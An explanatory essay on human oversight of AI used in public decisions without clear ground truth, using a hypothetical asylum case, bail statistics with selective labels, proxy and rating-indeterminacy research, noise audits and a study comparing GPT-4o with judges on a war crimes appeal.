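# Human oversight of AI decisions that have no clear ground truth

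## What does it mean for a decision to have no ground truth?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means any arrangement by which people can understand, correct, stop or set the terms of an AI system's decisions. Governments have relied on it heavily as algorithms have entered courts, welfare offices and child protection. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws and policy documents that call for human oversight or give guidance on it. Green describes the usual aim as quality control, in which a person catches the machine's mistakes. This makes sense when someone can recognise a mistake, but in many public decisions it is unclear how anyone could, because there is no agreed answer to compare the decision with.

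In a hypothetical asylum case, Miriam, 29, tells the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, that she belonged to an unregistered church in a country that bans such churches. She says police raided a prayer meeting and held her for three weeks, until an uncle bribed a guard. She has no arrest papers. She dated the raid to March in her first interview and to May in her second, and when the official asked why, she said she had made a mistake converting the date from her own country's calendar. She claimed asylum five months after arriving. A pastor in Leeds has written that she comes to church every Sunday. One caseworker reads the file and thinks she invented the detention, while an equally experienced colleague reads the same file and believes her. Neither can look up anything that would show who is right.

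Asylum officials often have little evidence beyond the claimant's own testimony, because documents are hard to authenticate and ill-treatment may leave no mark on the body (*Psychological Research Evidence in Refugee Status Determination*, 2023). In Canada, most refusals depend on a finding that the claimant is lying, according to *Investigating Deception Findings* (Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie, 2024).

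### Four ways to lack an answer

Ground truth is an answer that exists independently of the decision-maker and that others can use to judge whether a decision was right or wrong. The phrase comes from aerial and satellite mapping, where a surveyor walks the site to check what the picture seems to show. Machine-learning engineers use it for the labels they score a model against, such as whether a scan showed a tumour or a payment was fraudulent. If the only evidence for an official's decision is that colleagues with the same training would have decided the same way, the decision has no ground truth, because their agreement is not an independent check.

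Sometimes an answer exists but nobody sees it, or it comes too late to be useful. The police either held Miriam or they did not. If the Home Office sends her back, it will probably never learn what happens to her, and if it lets her stay, there is no return to observe. Bail decisions have the same gap, which statisticians call selective labels. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that defendant would have come back for trial.

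In other decisions, people can measure only a proxy for what they care about. A child protection office wants to know whether a child is safe at home, but its database records later referrals and removals into care. These proxy labels for safety depend partly on who happens to report whom.

Other disputes would remain even with complete information. Suppose a recording showed police shouting at Miriam's prayer group for an hour and sending everyone home. Both caseworkers could accept the recording and still disagree about whether such treatment, if it went on for years, would amount to persecution. A second recording would not settle the disagreement, because they interpret the standard differently.

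In some cases, the procedure itself defines the correct answer. When a final court decides what a vague statute requires, officials must then treat its ruling as what the statute requires. Critics may think the court reasoned badly, and a later court may overrule it, but neither can check the ruling against an independent correct answer.

Better records could in principle reveal an unseen outcome or improve a proxy, but they could not settle a disagreement over what "persecution" means. In asylum cases, even perfect records of outcomes would not show whether a decision was correct, because the test in British law is whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" of persecution on return. The Upper Tribunal restated in *DS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration appeal, that a one-in-ten chance is enough. If a hundred claimants each face exactly that risk and meet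 every other condition, all hundred qualify for protection, although about ninety of them would have come to no harm at home. Those ninety grants are not errors, because officials have to judge the risk of persecution rather than whether it would actually happen.

### Contested concepts and fair procedures

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) is the classic account of disagreements about a standard. In its opening example, people arguing over whether a picture is a work of art may not agree on what would settle the question, as they would if they were arguing over whether it was painted in oils. Gallie thought some concepts, like "work of art", praise an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently without contradicting themselves. New circumstances keep changing what the achievement involves, and those who use the concept know that others use it differently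 and have some grasp of the rival criteria. Gallie compared this to a bowling game with no points or umpires, in which one team concentrates on speed, others on direction or spin, and each team's supporters call their own side "the champions". Gallie argued that the supporters are disagreeing with each other rather than talking about different things, because all the teams learned the game from the same admired model and differ over which features of its play mattered most. Such disputes are "perfectly genuine", with respectable arguments on every side, though no argument can end them. Gallie's examples are all words of praise, whereas "neglect" and "persecution" condemn, but the account still seems to apply, since people who agree on the plain cases of neglect rank the elements of decent parenting differently. It applies less well to Miriam's truthfulness. Whether she is lying is a question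 of fact with most of the evidence missing, and calling it essentially contested would make it too easy to excuse a careless caseworker.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) classified procedures by whether a right result exists independently of the procedure and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. Perfect procedural justice, which Rawls thought rare in practice, meets both conditions. When several people share a cake, the fair result is equal slices, and having whoever cuts take the last piece guarantees it. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The right result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no rules of evidence always produce that result, even when the court follows them carefully. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent right result. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats,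 the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls added that somebody must actually carry out the procedure. Nobody may redistribute the gamblers' money at will and defend the result as one that fair betting could have produced.

Miriam's claim is mostly like the trial, because there is a truth about the detention, and interviews and appeals are imperfect ways of finding it. The vague statute is more like the betting table, but not entirely, since lawyers think some readings are better than others before any court has ruled. If a ruling is fair because of the hearing, then under Rawls's condition even a very accurate AI prediction of the ruling cannot replace it, because no hearing has been held. If the hearing is only a means of finding out what happened, that objection is much weaker, and there is a good case for preferring a more accurate method.

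### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI researchers distinguish between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks, terms that grew out of the problem of training and testing models. Jan Leike wrote about them in 2024 in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, a blog about making AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat them as ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. One example they give is working out the implications of a research paper.

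A fuzzy task can still have a ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues count recognising objects in a picture as fuzzy because it is hard to write down what makes something a bus, even though almost anyone can tell whether a bus is there. They worry about fuzzy tasks that are also "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about whether an output is correct is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Asylum officials may share errors too. Evans Cameron and colleagues point out that many popular notions about how to spot a liar are demonstrably untrustworthy. Ordinary casework includes no experiment that would expose them. "Hard to supervise" therefore describes the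 assessment of Miriam's honesty rather well. It fits the meaning of "persecution" less well, because judgement can only be systematically flawed if there is a right answer.

In *Benchmarking Real Work*, a series of posts on testing AI capabilities, a task counts as fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but nobody can easily check whether the work achieved it. According to the series, test designers tend to leave fuzzy tasks out because they are hard to grade. A model's high scores are therefore weaker evidence about decisions like Miriam's than about sums, proofs and programs.

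### Facts and judgement in the same file

Few real decisions fall wholly on one side.

| Decision | What someone can check | Main reason the rest lacks ground truth | Further reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation | Income, rates, arithmetic | None for the sum itself | Disputed standard at the edges, such as what counts as a business expense |
| Bail | Charges, past attendance at court | Unseen outcome for anyone the judge keeps in jail | Proxy: re-arrest stands in for danger |
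| Asylum credibility | Transcripts, travel records, country reports | Unseen outcome, and past events nobody can verify | Disputed standard: how much a discrepancy should count |
| Child-neglect screening | Earlier referrals, school attendance | Proxy: later referrals or removals stand in for harm | Disputed standard: what counts as neglect |
| Research grant | Budget, publications, soundness of the method | Disputed standard: what makes research worth funding | Late outcome, and none for a project that never gets money |
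| Reading of a vague statute | Wording, drafting history, earlier rulings | The procedure defines the answer | Disputed standard: wording against purpose |

The two sorts of question are closely linked in Miriam's file. Anyone can confirm from the transcripts that she said March and then May, and a phone call to Leeds would confirm the pastor's letter. An official must then judge what this evidence means for her claim. Section 32 of the *Nationality and Borders Act 2022* sets the order of questions. The official must first decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether Miriam has a characteristic, here her religion, that could make her fear persecution, and whether she does fear it. If so, the official applies the lower standard of reasonable likelihood to what would happen on her return, including whether the state would protect her. The official also considers whether she could live safely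 in another part of the country.

The Upper Tribunal said the question about the characteristic needs a specific finding of fact. It also relied on a 2000 judgment in which Lord Justice Sedley wrote that the issues under the Refugee Convention are "evaluative, not factual", with the established facts serving as signposts towards a conclusion. These positions conflict less than they may seem to, because an official need not prove each item in the file separately. Each item gets "the weight, great or little, due to it", and the official draws the conclusion from the whole. The law constrains this weighing to some extent. Officials must allow for trauma, age and culture, for instance, and must not refuse someone merely because she has told lies. But nobody has fixed the weights, so two caseworkers who follow all these rules can still disagree about March and May.

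The same section illustrates the table's last row. In 2024 the tribunal told judges to take the claim "at its highest", meaning to assume it is true, when considering the question about the characteristic. In 2026 it withdrew that sentence, because assuming a claim is true is not the same as finding it probably true. A judge who followed the 2024 guidance in 2025 was wrong under the 2026 ruling, even though that guidance was in force at the time.

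Legislators can reduce how much of a decision is open to dispute by writing a rule instead of a standard. Green explains that rules have clear definitions and bring consistency, while standards give officials discretion to respond to particular circumstances, and that there is no objectively correct balance between them. Suppose a rule held that any discrepancy of more than a month counts against the claimant. A computer could apply it to Miriam and an auditor could check the result, but the audit would show only that the computer had followed the rule. Whether muddled dates are a sign of lying would be as doubtful as before, but the person who drafted the rule would have decided the question for every claimant.

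### Where the human stands

Suppose an AI system reads Miriam's transcripts and recommends refusal. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe the usual roles for a person, drawing on European Union guidelines from 2019. A human in the loop takes an active part in each decision. In Miriam's case, a caseworker reads the recommendation and must accept or change it before she hears anything. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself, and intervenes if something looks wrong. Miriam's refusal might then go out without anyone having read her file, unless the software flagged it.

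"Over the loop" is used more loosely. Some people use it to mean "on the loop", but it is more useful as a term for people who make decisions about the system rather than individual cases, such as whether the Home Office should use it at all, what it should look for and how much a discrepancy should count. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a similar role, "human-in-command", for people with ultimate authority over a system's objectives. But their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, a role that is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop.

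The difference between reviewing single outputs and governing the system that produces them matters more than the labels. Green uses "human oversight" only for the first, in which a person makes a judgement when an algorithm gives its prediction in one case, and contrasts it with institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify the algorithm publicly before using it. Both are human oversight in the broader sense, and they catch different problems. A caseworker with Miriam's file can ask her to work through the calendar again, which a committee won't do. But the caseworker sees only one recommendation at a time. Someone has to look across thousands of files to notice that the system advises refusal whenever two dates disagree, and someone with authority over the system has to decide whether it should. A caseworker who disagrees with this pattern can change the result for Miriam, but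 the next claimant who muddles a date will get the same recommendation.

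## Why can't outcome data settle whether an AI decided well?

Anyone with authority over the system that advised refusing Miriam would want to know how its earlier recommendations turned out. Developers usually check this by running the model on past cases held back from training and counting how often its predictions match the recorded results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that good scores on this test do not show that a decision system helps anyone. Wisconsin, for example, gave its schools a model that predicted which students would drop out, and an observational study suggested that it did little or nothing for the students. Even a correct warning doesn't help a student if the school has no help to offer. In bail, asylum and child protection, even measuring accuracy is a problem, because the recorded result may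 be the wrong thing to compare the prediction with, and for many people there is no result at all.

### What the label stands for

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces how the label in a dataset comes to differ from what the decision is about. Its framework is built around five variables, which a bail hearing can illustrate. Y* is the target, which the judge cares about but nobody observes, such as whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. Y is the recorded proxy for that target, usually re-arrest. D is the decision, and X is the information available to the model, such as the charge and the criminal record. Z is whatever the judge knows and the model does not, such as an employer's offer in court to rehire the defendant.

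A developer who trains a model on Y predicts Y from X and treats Y as a measure of Y*. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call the second step the measurement model. Anyone can check the prediction on held-back cases, but those cases cannot test the measurement model because they contain Y and not Y*. Developers often leave this step unstated. In American health care, a model that predicted the cost of patients' treatment served as a guide to their medical need. This choice of label led to racial disparities in who got extra help, which can happen even when a model predicts cost very well.

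Outcome measurement error is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome (Y) and the actual outcome (Y*). Police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people, so two equally dangerous defendants can have different records if one lives on a street that police patrol more heavily.

Decisions can also bias the data by changing what happens next, which is called an intervention effect. If social workers visit a family and the child stays safe, the database records a good outcome, and a model trained on it may rate similar families as low-risk even though the visits protected the child. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Coston and others showing that models which ignore intervention effects underestimate the risk for the people who would benefit most from help. Selective labels are a separate problem, in which outcomes exist only after certain decisions, and selection bias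 makes it worse. If judges used to jail most defendants of a certain kind, the data contain few releases of that kind, and models do predict re-arrest less well for groups that judges historically denied bail.

The last of the five biases is confounding, which arises when Z influences both the decision and the outcome. An employer's support makes a judge more likely to release a defendant and probably makes the defendant less likely to reoffend. Released defendants therefore look safer than the full group of defendants with the same charge and record would be. Adjusting for X cannot remove this difference, because the data don't include the employer's support.

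When a decision has no influence on the outcome, as when people estimate the nutritional content of a meal, measurement error is the only one of these biases that applies. Many laboratory experiments on how people work with AI use tasks like this. Information available to the person but not the model gives the person an advantage in these tasks, but in bail or child protection it also introduces error into the model's training data. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that only a small fraction examined anything related to these biases, which makes those experiments weaker evidence about courts and welfare offices.

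An agency can still get some evidence about a proxy by checking it against another outcome. If it trains a model to predict foster care placement, it can check whether children with high scores are also admitted to hospital more often later, a method known as outcome cross-validation. Agreement makes it more plausible that placements and admissions both reflect harm to the child. This evidence is weaker if something else, such as a family's frequent contact with doctors and teachers, makes both more likely to be recorded.

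### The outcomes that never happened

Suppose re-arrest were exactly what the court wanted to predict. Judges hear 1,000 defendants and release 600, and the police re-arrest 120 of the 600, or 20%. A model trained on these records learns P(Y | X, D=1), the probability of re-arrest for someone with features X whom a judge chose to release. To use the model on everyone, the court needs P(Y | X), the probability of re-arrest if it released everybody with those features. The two are related like this:

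P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, D=1) × P(D=1 | X) + P(Y | X, D=0) × P(D=0 | X)

Of a thousand defendants whose files look alike, 600 were released, and police re-arrested 20% of them, or 12% of the full thousand. Nobody has observed how many of the 400 jailed defendants police would have re-arrested had they gone free. If the number is zero, the re-arrest rate with everyone released would be 12%. If it is all 400, the rate would be 52%. The records fit every rate in between equally well.

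More records of the same kind do not help. As the dataset grows, a model's error rate on the labelled cases approaches its error rate for people whom judges released, which generally differs from its error rate for everyone (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*).

The recorded outcomes may not even be enough to tell which of two models is better. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) imagines a population in which 25% of the outcomes are recorded, half of them positive. One model always predicts a positive outcome and the other always predicts a negative one, so each is wrong in half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is negative, the first model is wrong about seven-eighths of the population and the second about one-eighth. If every hidden outcome is positive, these figures are reversed. The ranking also reverses on Mansouri's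 preferred measure, the average loss over the worst cases.

Comparisons between judges and AI in bail cases are lopsided because a court can see how a release went only if the judge released the defendant. It can check the cases where the model would have jailed someone the judge released, but not those where the model would have released someone the judge jailed. The court can therefore collect direct evidence that its judges were too lenient, but not that they were too harsh. For decisions like Miriam's, there is hardly any direct evidence of either error, except what an appeal might reveal.

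### Narrowing the range

Statisticians can narrow the range of 12% to 52%, but only by making assumptions. The most convenient assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among defendants with the same X, those jailed would have behaved just like those released. The rate is then 20% for both groups. Anyone who thinks judges learn something useful in the courtroom has to reject this assumption, because such judges would jail the more dangerous of two defendants who look identical on file.

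Differences between judges offer a way around this problem. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so people jailed by a strict judge resemble people released by a lenient one. Suppose the figures above came from a strict judge, and a lenient judge also heard 1,000 defendants and released 900, of whom the police re-arrested 210. The lenient judge's records alone put the overall re-arrest rate between 21% and 31%, depending on what the other 100 would have done if released. Since the two caseloads are alike, the true rate must lie within both judges' ranges, and is therefore between 21% and 31%. Chen and colleagues prove that taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across judges gives the tightest range possible from such data. The method requires that judges differ in leniency, that their assignment is unrelated to unrecorded facts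 about the defendants, and that the choice of judge affects the outcome only through the decision to release. The last condition would fail if a lenient judge released people under strict curfews.

Earlier researchers, including Lakkaraju and Kleinberg, used the same variation to compare algorithms with judges, by a method called contraction. It starts from the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, because their outcomes are on record. The algorithm selects the 300 it rates most dangerous and counts them as jailed, which leaves 600, as many as the strict judge released. If the police re-arrested 90 of those 600, compared with 120 of the strict judge's 600, the algorithm did better at the same release rate. Chen and colleagues call the method heuristic, but they report that it showed algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing reoffending. That is evidence against leaving bail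 entirely to judges. But contraction can only test rules stricter than the most lenient judge. It leaves that judge's 100 refusals in place, so it cannot test a model's decision to release any of those 100 people.

With a stronger assumption, the range shrinks to one figure. The lenient judge released 300 more people than the strict one, and there were 90 more re-arrests, so Chen and colleagues' formula divides 90 by 300 and puts the rate for everyone at 30%. This is right only if the gap in leniency between the judges is unrelated to whatever makes some defendants more dangerous than their files suggest. The example gives reason to doubt this. At a rate of 30%, 300 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants would have been re-arrested if all had been released. Only 210 re-arrests came from the 900 who were released, so 90 of the 100 who stayed in jail would also have had to be re-arrested if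 released, and few judges can be that good at spotting danger. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption very strong and often implausible. They also tested both approaches on 10,459 home-loan records, hiding some of the known repayment outcomes and training classifiers on the rest. Classifiers trained on the range did better than those trained on the single figure, even in the tests where the strong assumption held.

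Mansouri asks the user to set a limit, written Γ, on the factor by which the odds of an outcome among hidden cases can differ from the odds among observed cases with the same features. Among the 600 people whom the strict judge released, the odds of re-arrest are 1 to 4. If Γ is 2, the odds for the 400 in jail lie between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2. Their re-arrest rate is then between 11% and 33%, and the overall rate is between about 16% and 25%. If Γ is 1, the overall rate is 20%, the same as under the missing-at-random assumption. Γ can't be determined from the bail records. Two experts who disagree about how well judges spot danger will choose different values and get different ranges, but they can at least see where they disagree.

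The same paper gives a method for choosing which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering. In experiments on loans with known repayments, Mansouri recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Choosing them with this method removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The method suits cases in which the outcome exists somewhere, such as when a patient later went to a hospital outside the network. It can't help with a jailed defendant, because nobody can look up what the defendant would have done if released.

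Data can sometimes establish that one decision rule is more accurate than another, whatever the missing outcomes are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows how to do this by assuming that the existing rule was right wherever the outcome is missing. Suppose the existing rule and a new one disagree about 100 defendants, and outcomes are on record for 70 of them. The new rule was right about 60 of the 70 and the existing rule about 10. Even if the existing rule was right about all the other 30, the new rule was right more often, by 60 to 40.

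Liu, Molinari and Velez look for a new rule that wins in this way within each of two groups, such as two racial groups, without widening the gap in how often each group gets a given decision. Their method needs recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it doesn't work where officials always refuse. They add that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but a developer who calculates accuracy from observed outcomes alone may overstate it where it matters most, for instance if the defendants whom judges jailed would not have reoffended.

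These methods all assume that people keep behaving as they did when the records were made. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) drops that assumption and studies a model whose publication changes both how people behave and which outcomes the agency sees. Claimants who hear that a system penalises inconsistent dates may rehearse their dates before the interview. The previous year's files would then describe people who had no reason to rehearse.

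### Goals that the label leaves out

Even a complete record of re-arrests would omit much of what a bail judge has to consider. The law presumes that defendants are innocent before trial, and those who are jailed can lose their jobs or leave their children without a carer. Researchers call these considerations omitted payoffs because they affect how good a decision is but aren't included in the label. If an analyst compares judges with an algorithm on re-arrest alone, a judge's decision to release a slightly riskier defendant so that she can look after her children will look like a mistake.

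Chouldechova and colleagues proposed a thought experiment for finding such omissions, which Guerdan, Wu and colleagues recommend and call the Oracle Test. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what concerns remain. A court with a perfect forecast of re-arrest would still have to decide whether one shoplifting offence next month justifies keeping someone in jail until trial. In child protection, even a perfect forecast of which children will go into care would partly be a forecast of the child protection office's own decisions.

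An agency may also never have settled on one goal. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe research by Johnson and Zhang on how American agencies decided who should get housing vouchers first. The priority rules combined local ties, health needs and traditional ideas about who deserves help, and were not aimed at any particular housing outcome. If a developer had picked one outcome and trained a model to predict it, that choice would have changed the policy, even if everyone involved called it technical.

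However, an official could excuse almost any pattern of decisions by citing a goal that nobody recorded. One way to test such an excuse is to list the goals, weight them in different ways and see whether the conclusion changes. *Triage Score* (2026) does this with an experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen share of their cases. It estimates the value of decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the AI and by the AI alone, under various assumptions about how good or bad each result is. If judges working alone came last under every weighting that anyone was willing to defend, citing other goals would not justify their decisions. If the order changed with the weights, people would still have to argue about which weights to use, because the experiment can't determine them.

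### When people write the labels

When outcomes are missing, developers often ask people to estimate them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for cardiac arrest patients. In 1,429 of the 2,497 cases, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another condition such as organ failure had intervened, so nobody could know whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Some earlier researchers had recorded such patients as bad outcomes, but a model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment.

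Three to five experts had estimated each of these patients' chances of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe and score models on them separately from the known outcomes. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give the other patients quite different chances of recovery. Bringing the team's own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the patients with known outcomes. A hospital that compared models only on known outcomes would not have known it had this choice. Other researchers go further and treat consistent agreement among experts as a substitute for the outcome.

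The heart specialists were estimating a fact, but someone who decides whether a file shows neglect, or whether an online comment is toxic, is applying a standard. The usual way to turn several such opinions into one label is to take a vote. Suppose 100 caseworkers read the same file, and 60 say it shows neglect while 40 say it does not. Majority voting produces a "gold label" of yes, just as a unanimous vote would, and an AI that answers no is then counted as wrong. If the office asks only three people drawn at random from a large workforce with the same split, the majority will be yes about 65% of the time and no about 35%, depending on who is drawn.

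Gold labels can also make a model look better than it is. Over many files on which caseworkers split 60–40, a model that always sided with the larger group would score 100%, while the caseworkers would average 60%. Its higher score would show that it can predict how most of them vote, not that it understands neglect better than they do.

A vote also doesn't show why people disagreed. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable because the instructions are vague or some context is missing. The paper focuses on AI judges, language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Developers validate these judges by checking their grades against human labels. Most rating tasks force people to pick one answer, but raters can instead give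 a response set, marking every answer that could reasonably apply.

The 60–40 vote could come from 60 caseworkers who think only yes is defensible and 40 who think only no is. It could also come from 20 who think only yes is defensible and 80 who would accept either answer and split evenly when forced to choose. Forty people reject the finding of neglect in the first office, while nobody does in the second. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish between these situations unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable, such as choosing a clearly defined "maybe".

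To find out how much this matters, the researchers tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. For each measure of agreement with human raters, they picked the judge that scored best, then tested how well it filtered out unwanted content and estimated how common that content was. Judges picked by the standard forced-choice measures performed as much as 31% worse than judges picked with response sets, according to the published version of the paper. The main cause was that people and models resolved the same doubt differently when they had to choose one answer.

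A model's rank could change greatly with the scoring method. In an August 2025 draft that covered eight models, the model that ranked first at judging toxicity when scored by response sets ranked second from last when scored by forced choice. This evidence is limited because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The team had to assume how often a person who gave one answer would also have accepted the other, and they repeated the analysis over a range of assumptions. The models were current in 2024 and are now far behind the best, but the proof about forced choices does not depend on the choice of models.

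Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues recommend telling raters how to resolve doubt wherever possible, and collecting response sets where it isn't. In their tests, about 100 items with both a forced choice and a response set were enough to correct a larger collection of forced choices almost as well as full response sets would have. Someone still has to decide what happens to the doubtful items. A website may choose to remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading. An official who finds it equally reasonable to believe Miriam and to doubt her must still decide yes or no. Whether she gets protection then depends on the standard of proof, which lawmakers and courts have chosen.

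### What better data could fix

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcome labels that exist for everyone but are hidden for the people a decision-maker rejects from labels that exist only for the people it accepts. Whether the police held Miriam is a hidden label, which a custody record could reveal. Whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan is undefined, because there was no loan. Linking databases and following people up for longer can recover hidden labels but not undefined ones. An agency can still learn how people like the rejected borrower tend to behave, by approving a random sample of borderline applications or by using differences in how officials decide, but this gives a rate for a group and doesn't verify the individual decision. For asylum, the random experiment would mean sending people back at random to find out who came to harm, which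 no agency could justify.

Better measurement can also bring a proxy closer to its target. Surveys of victims, for instance, pick up crimes that never led to an arrest. But since the target itself stays unobserved, people have to argue that the new measure is closer to what they care about, and they may disagree.

More data cannot determine how much risk justifies jail or how to weigh a child's safety against a family's privacy, just as it cannot determine what "persecution" means. Evidence can inform people's views on these questions and show how widely those views differ. But any answer in a dataset would come from whoever wrote the labels, and an AI with a perfect score would be one that always agreed with them.

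## How do human and AI judgements compare when there is no answer key?

Caseworkers often disagree with each other, so an AI that always agreed with one would often disagree with another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave contested decisions to people, because the result can depend on who gets the file. Researchers can show this disagreement without knowing the right answer, by giving several people the same case and comparing their decisions.

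### Measuring disagreement

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. They distinguish it from bias, which is an average error in one direction. Suppose five judges read the same burglary file and give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6. If the right sentence were 3 years, the bias would be 3 years too many. The noise is the standard deviation of the five sentences, about 2.8 years. Together they account for the judges' total error:

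mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here that is 9 + 8 = 17. If the right sentence were 8 years, the bias would change, but the noise would still be 2.8 because it depends only on how much the judges differ from each other.

In a noise audit, an organisation writes realistic case files, asks its professionals to decide each one without conferring, and calculates how much their decisions vary. If everyone decides many cases, the audit can also show where the variation comes from. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), and some are lenient in general but hard on, say, fraud (pattern noise). The same judge may also decide the same case differently on another day (occasion noise).

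In a 1981 study by Clancy and colleagues, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges all agreed on whether to impose prison in only three of the 16 cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculate that two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average for the same case. Differences in judges' overall severity (level noise) and in how they responded to particular cases (pattern noise) contributed about equally, so persuading the harshest judges to be more lenient would have left much of the disagreement.

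Congress responded to such findings with sentencing guidelines. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that two judges' average sentences typically differed by 17% just before the guidelines and 11% in the years after. Rules can therefore reduce noise without AI, although these guidelines have been only advisory since 2005.

The gaps in asylum decisions can be wider. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reports that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian claimants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. The two judges heard different claimants, so this was not an audit, but it is hard to believe that their caseloads differed enough to explain the gap.

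Some of this variation may be acceptable. A legislature that gives officials discretion accepts that reasonable people will sometimes use it differently, and an audit can't show how much of the variation falls within what the legislature accepted. But a claimant who loses before the stricter judge in Miami would struggle to see that judge's availability as a justification for the result.

### When experience deserves trust

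Years of practice can teach officials to notice things that a file does not show, but only under certain conditions. Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to be reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have been able to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander who misjudges a burning building usually finds out within minutes. Someone who picks shares gets plenty of feedback, but the cues are too weak to teach much. People can feel just as sure when neither condition holds, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted.

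Miriam's caseworker has neither reliable signs of lying nor reliable feedback. A discrepancy is a weak sign of lying, because honest people muddle dates too, and even a successful appeal months later would not show for certain who had told the truth. Over twenty years, a caseworker could learn a lot about what managers and tribunals accept without getting any better at recognising the truth.

Kahneman and Klein noted that algorithms often beat people where cues are weak, because they apply the cues consistently. But a model trained on the caseworkers' decisions would only apply their habits more consistently.

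The lack of feedback means that long experience is not enough to justify officials' reading of what counts as persecution, and that they need to give reasons other people can examine. It doesn't show that they are bad at deciding what counts, since that is not a question of fact.

### The war crimes appeal

Researchers have also compared people and language models by giving both the same case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges, and later 91 law students, decide an appeal based on a real case at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A commander had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he was guilty of aiding the crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

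Each participant read one of four versions of the appeal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. An earlier ruling favoured either upholding or overturning the conviction. The ruling was legally relevant, though not binding, and the defendant's attitude after the war was supposed to be irrelevant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times for each version. The results show how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report between the groups.

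| Defendant | Earlier ruling favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Sympathy made a large difference to the judges, who upheld 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the other's. The earlier ruling had no statistically significant effect on them. The earlier ruling did make a large difference to the students and GPT-4o, while sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. Posner and Saran describe the model as a "formalist", which decides by the legal materials alone, and the judges as "realists", who also respond to morality, policy or the people in front of them.

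Each figure for the judges is based on only about eight people, which may explain why the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the earlier ruling favoured overturning it. GPT-4o often departed from formalism, upholding about three-quarters of the convictions even when the earlier ruling favoured overturning them, perhaps because most appeals in its training data failed. Its answers also showed occasion noise. When Posner and Saran repeated the 100 runs with settings meant to reproduce each answer, 24 outcomes changed, although the overall pattern stayed the same.

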